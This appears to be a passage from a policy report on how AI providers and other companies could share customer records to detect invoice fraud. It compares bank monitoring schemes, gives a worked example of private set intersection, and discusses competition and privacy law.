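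The Netherlands went furthest in joining records of real customers. Five banks, including ING, Rabobank and ABN AMRO, founded Transactie Monitoring Nederland in 2020 to examine their business customers' payments together. The company replaced customers' names with codes and sent its alerts back to the banks concerned. The government planned a law to let the banks expand this monitoring, but the Dutch data protection authority warned that the law would open the way to mass surveillance. The European Union then adopted its new anti-money-laundering regulation, which allows banks to share information mainly about higher-risk customers. Joint monitoring of all customers was no longer viable, and in 2024 the banks announced that they would wind the company down.

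The schemes that have survived start with a suspicion about a particular customer:

| Scheme | Who can share | When | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, 2001 | American financial institutions that register with FinCEN | When they suspect money laundering or terrorist financing | Sharing is voluntary; banks may not reveal that they filed a suspicious activity report |
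| COSMIC, Singapore, 2024 | Six large banks, on a platform run by the central bank | When a customer shows enough warning signs | It began with three risks, including the misuse of companies |
| Article 75 of the EU regulation, from July 2027 | Banks and other regulated firms in a partnership | Mainly for higher-risk customers | Supervisors must check the partnership before it starts |

Section 314(b) also protects banks from lawsuits over what they share, since a customer could otherwise sue a bank that passed on a false suspicion. Under COSMIC, a bank can ask another about a customer who shows some warning signs, volunteer information when the signs are stronger, and alert all the members in the most serious cases. Under the European regulation, a bank must assess the shared information itself and cannot drop a customer only because another member has raised a concern.

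That last rule would matter for AI accounts. If six providers all closed a customer's accounts because one of them had a suspicion, a single mistake could cut an honest timber merchant off from most of the leading models.

If companies share records only after a suspicion, task splitting can prevent the sharing from starting. In the invoice case, no company may be suspicious enough to ask the first question. Sharing works better once the furniture maker has complained, because every company can then search its records for the fraudster's bank account number.

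### Comparing lists without revealing them

Companies can compare such details without showing each other their customers' data. One method, private set intersection, lets two companies find the items that appear on both lists while hiding the rest.

Suppose the AI provider and the mail service each have a list of bank account numbers from letters about new bank details. Scrambling each number with a public formula, known as a hash, would let them compare the lists but wouldn't keep the numbers secret. An eight-digit number has only 100 million possible values, so anyone who received the scrambled list could run every possible value through the same formula and recover the originals.

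Private set intersection prevents this with two secret keys. The companies first use a public formula to turn each account number into a starting number. Each company then raises its starting numbers to a secret power, keeping only the remainder after division by an agreed prime. They swap lists, and each raises the other's numbers to its own secret power in the same way. The order of the two steps doesn't matter, because (*x*ᵃ)ᵇ = (*x*ᵇ)ᵃ, so an account on both lists ends up as the same number.

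With a prime of 23, a secret power of 3 for the provider and 5 for the mail service, the calculation goes like this:

| List | Account holder | Starting number | After the list owner's key | After both keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI provider | Fraudster | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| AI provider | Baker | 9 | 16 | 6 |
| Mail service | Fraudster | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| Mail service | Florist | 13 | 4 | 18 |

The provider sends 18 and 16 to the mail service, which raises them to the fifth power and returns 3 and 6 in the same order. The mail service also sends 12 and 4, which the provider turns into 3 and 18. Only the 3 appears in both results, so the provider knows that its first account is also on the mail service's list. It learns nothing about the florist except that the list has one more entry. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can work backwards to the secret powers.

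The provider could then look up the session that produced the letter, and the mail service could look up the account that sent it. Neither would have found the supplier profile this way, because the profile contains no bank details. The provider could find the profile only if the fraudster had used the same AI account for both requests or left some other link between two accounts.

The method finds only exact matches, so it works for account numbers, passwords and files but would miss a letter that the fraudster has reworded. A dishonest participant could also put guesses on its list to find out whether the other company has them, so the companies need limits on how many items each may submit and how often. A match doesn't prove fraud, because a merchant that really has changed banks would also produce one.

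### What AI companies share, and what the law allows

AI companies mostly share information about threats rather than about ordinary customers, as Anthropic did after the distillation campaigns. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. The forum has published little about how often they use it. Such an agreement could help two providers that have both noticed something suspicious, but it doesn't oblige either to search its logs when a furniture maker complains.

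Online platforms have gone further in sharing information to fight child abuse. Through a programme called Lantern, which began in 2023, companies such as Google, Meta and Discord share signals about accounts that have broken their rules, including email addresses and usernames. During the pilot, the file-hosting service Mega shared web addresses that led Meta to remove more than 10,000 profiles, pages and accounts. Each company has to check a signal against its own rules before it acts. Lantern is a promising model for AI providers, but it deals with material that is illegal in itself. A signal about something legal, such as a supplier profile, would need much more explanation.

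Competition law is less of an obstacle than companies sometimes fear. In 2014 the American competition authorities said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law, because technical details about an attacker are very different from prices or business plans. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 then exempted such exchanges from antitrust law. But Congress let the act lapse for six weeks in the autumn of 2025 and then renewed it for short periods, so companies can't build a permanent system on it with much confidence. The act's definition of a threat also excludes conduct that only breaks a service's consumer terms, and may exclude invoice fraud that involves no hacking.

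The main risk under competition law comes from what providers agree to do after they share information. Providers that tell each other about a fraudster's bank account are protecting their services. But if they agreed not to serve anyone on a shared list, they could be organising a boycott, particularly if the list included a reseller that undercut their prices. The risk is lower if each provider decides for itself whom to serve.

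Privacy law is harder to satisfy. In the European Union, a company can often share personal data to prevent fraud if it has a legitimate interest in doing so, the sharing is necessary, and the customer's interests don't outweigh its own. A bank account number that has already appeared in a fraud complaint could meet that test, but a month of a customer's conversations almost certainly would not. The rules are stricter for data about criminal offences, which a list of suspected fraudsters may well contain. Encrypting or scrambling the list doesn't necessarily exempt it from privacy law.

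The United States has no general federal privacy law of this kind, but the Stored Communications Act restricts what communications services may disclose. The restrictions are stricter for the contents of messages than for account records, which a service may give to another company more freely than to the government. How far the act covers conversations with an AI model is unsettled. If it does apply, the AI provider could tell the mail service which account produced the fraudulent letter, but it could generally give the same record to the police only in an emergency or in response to a court order or subpoena.
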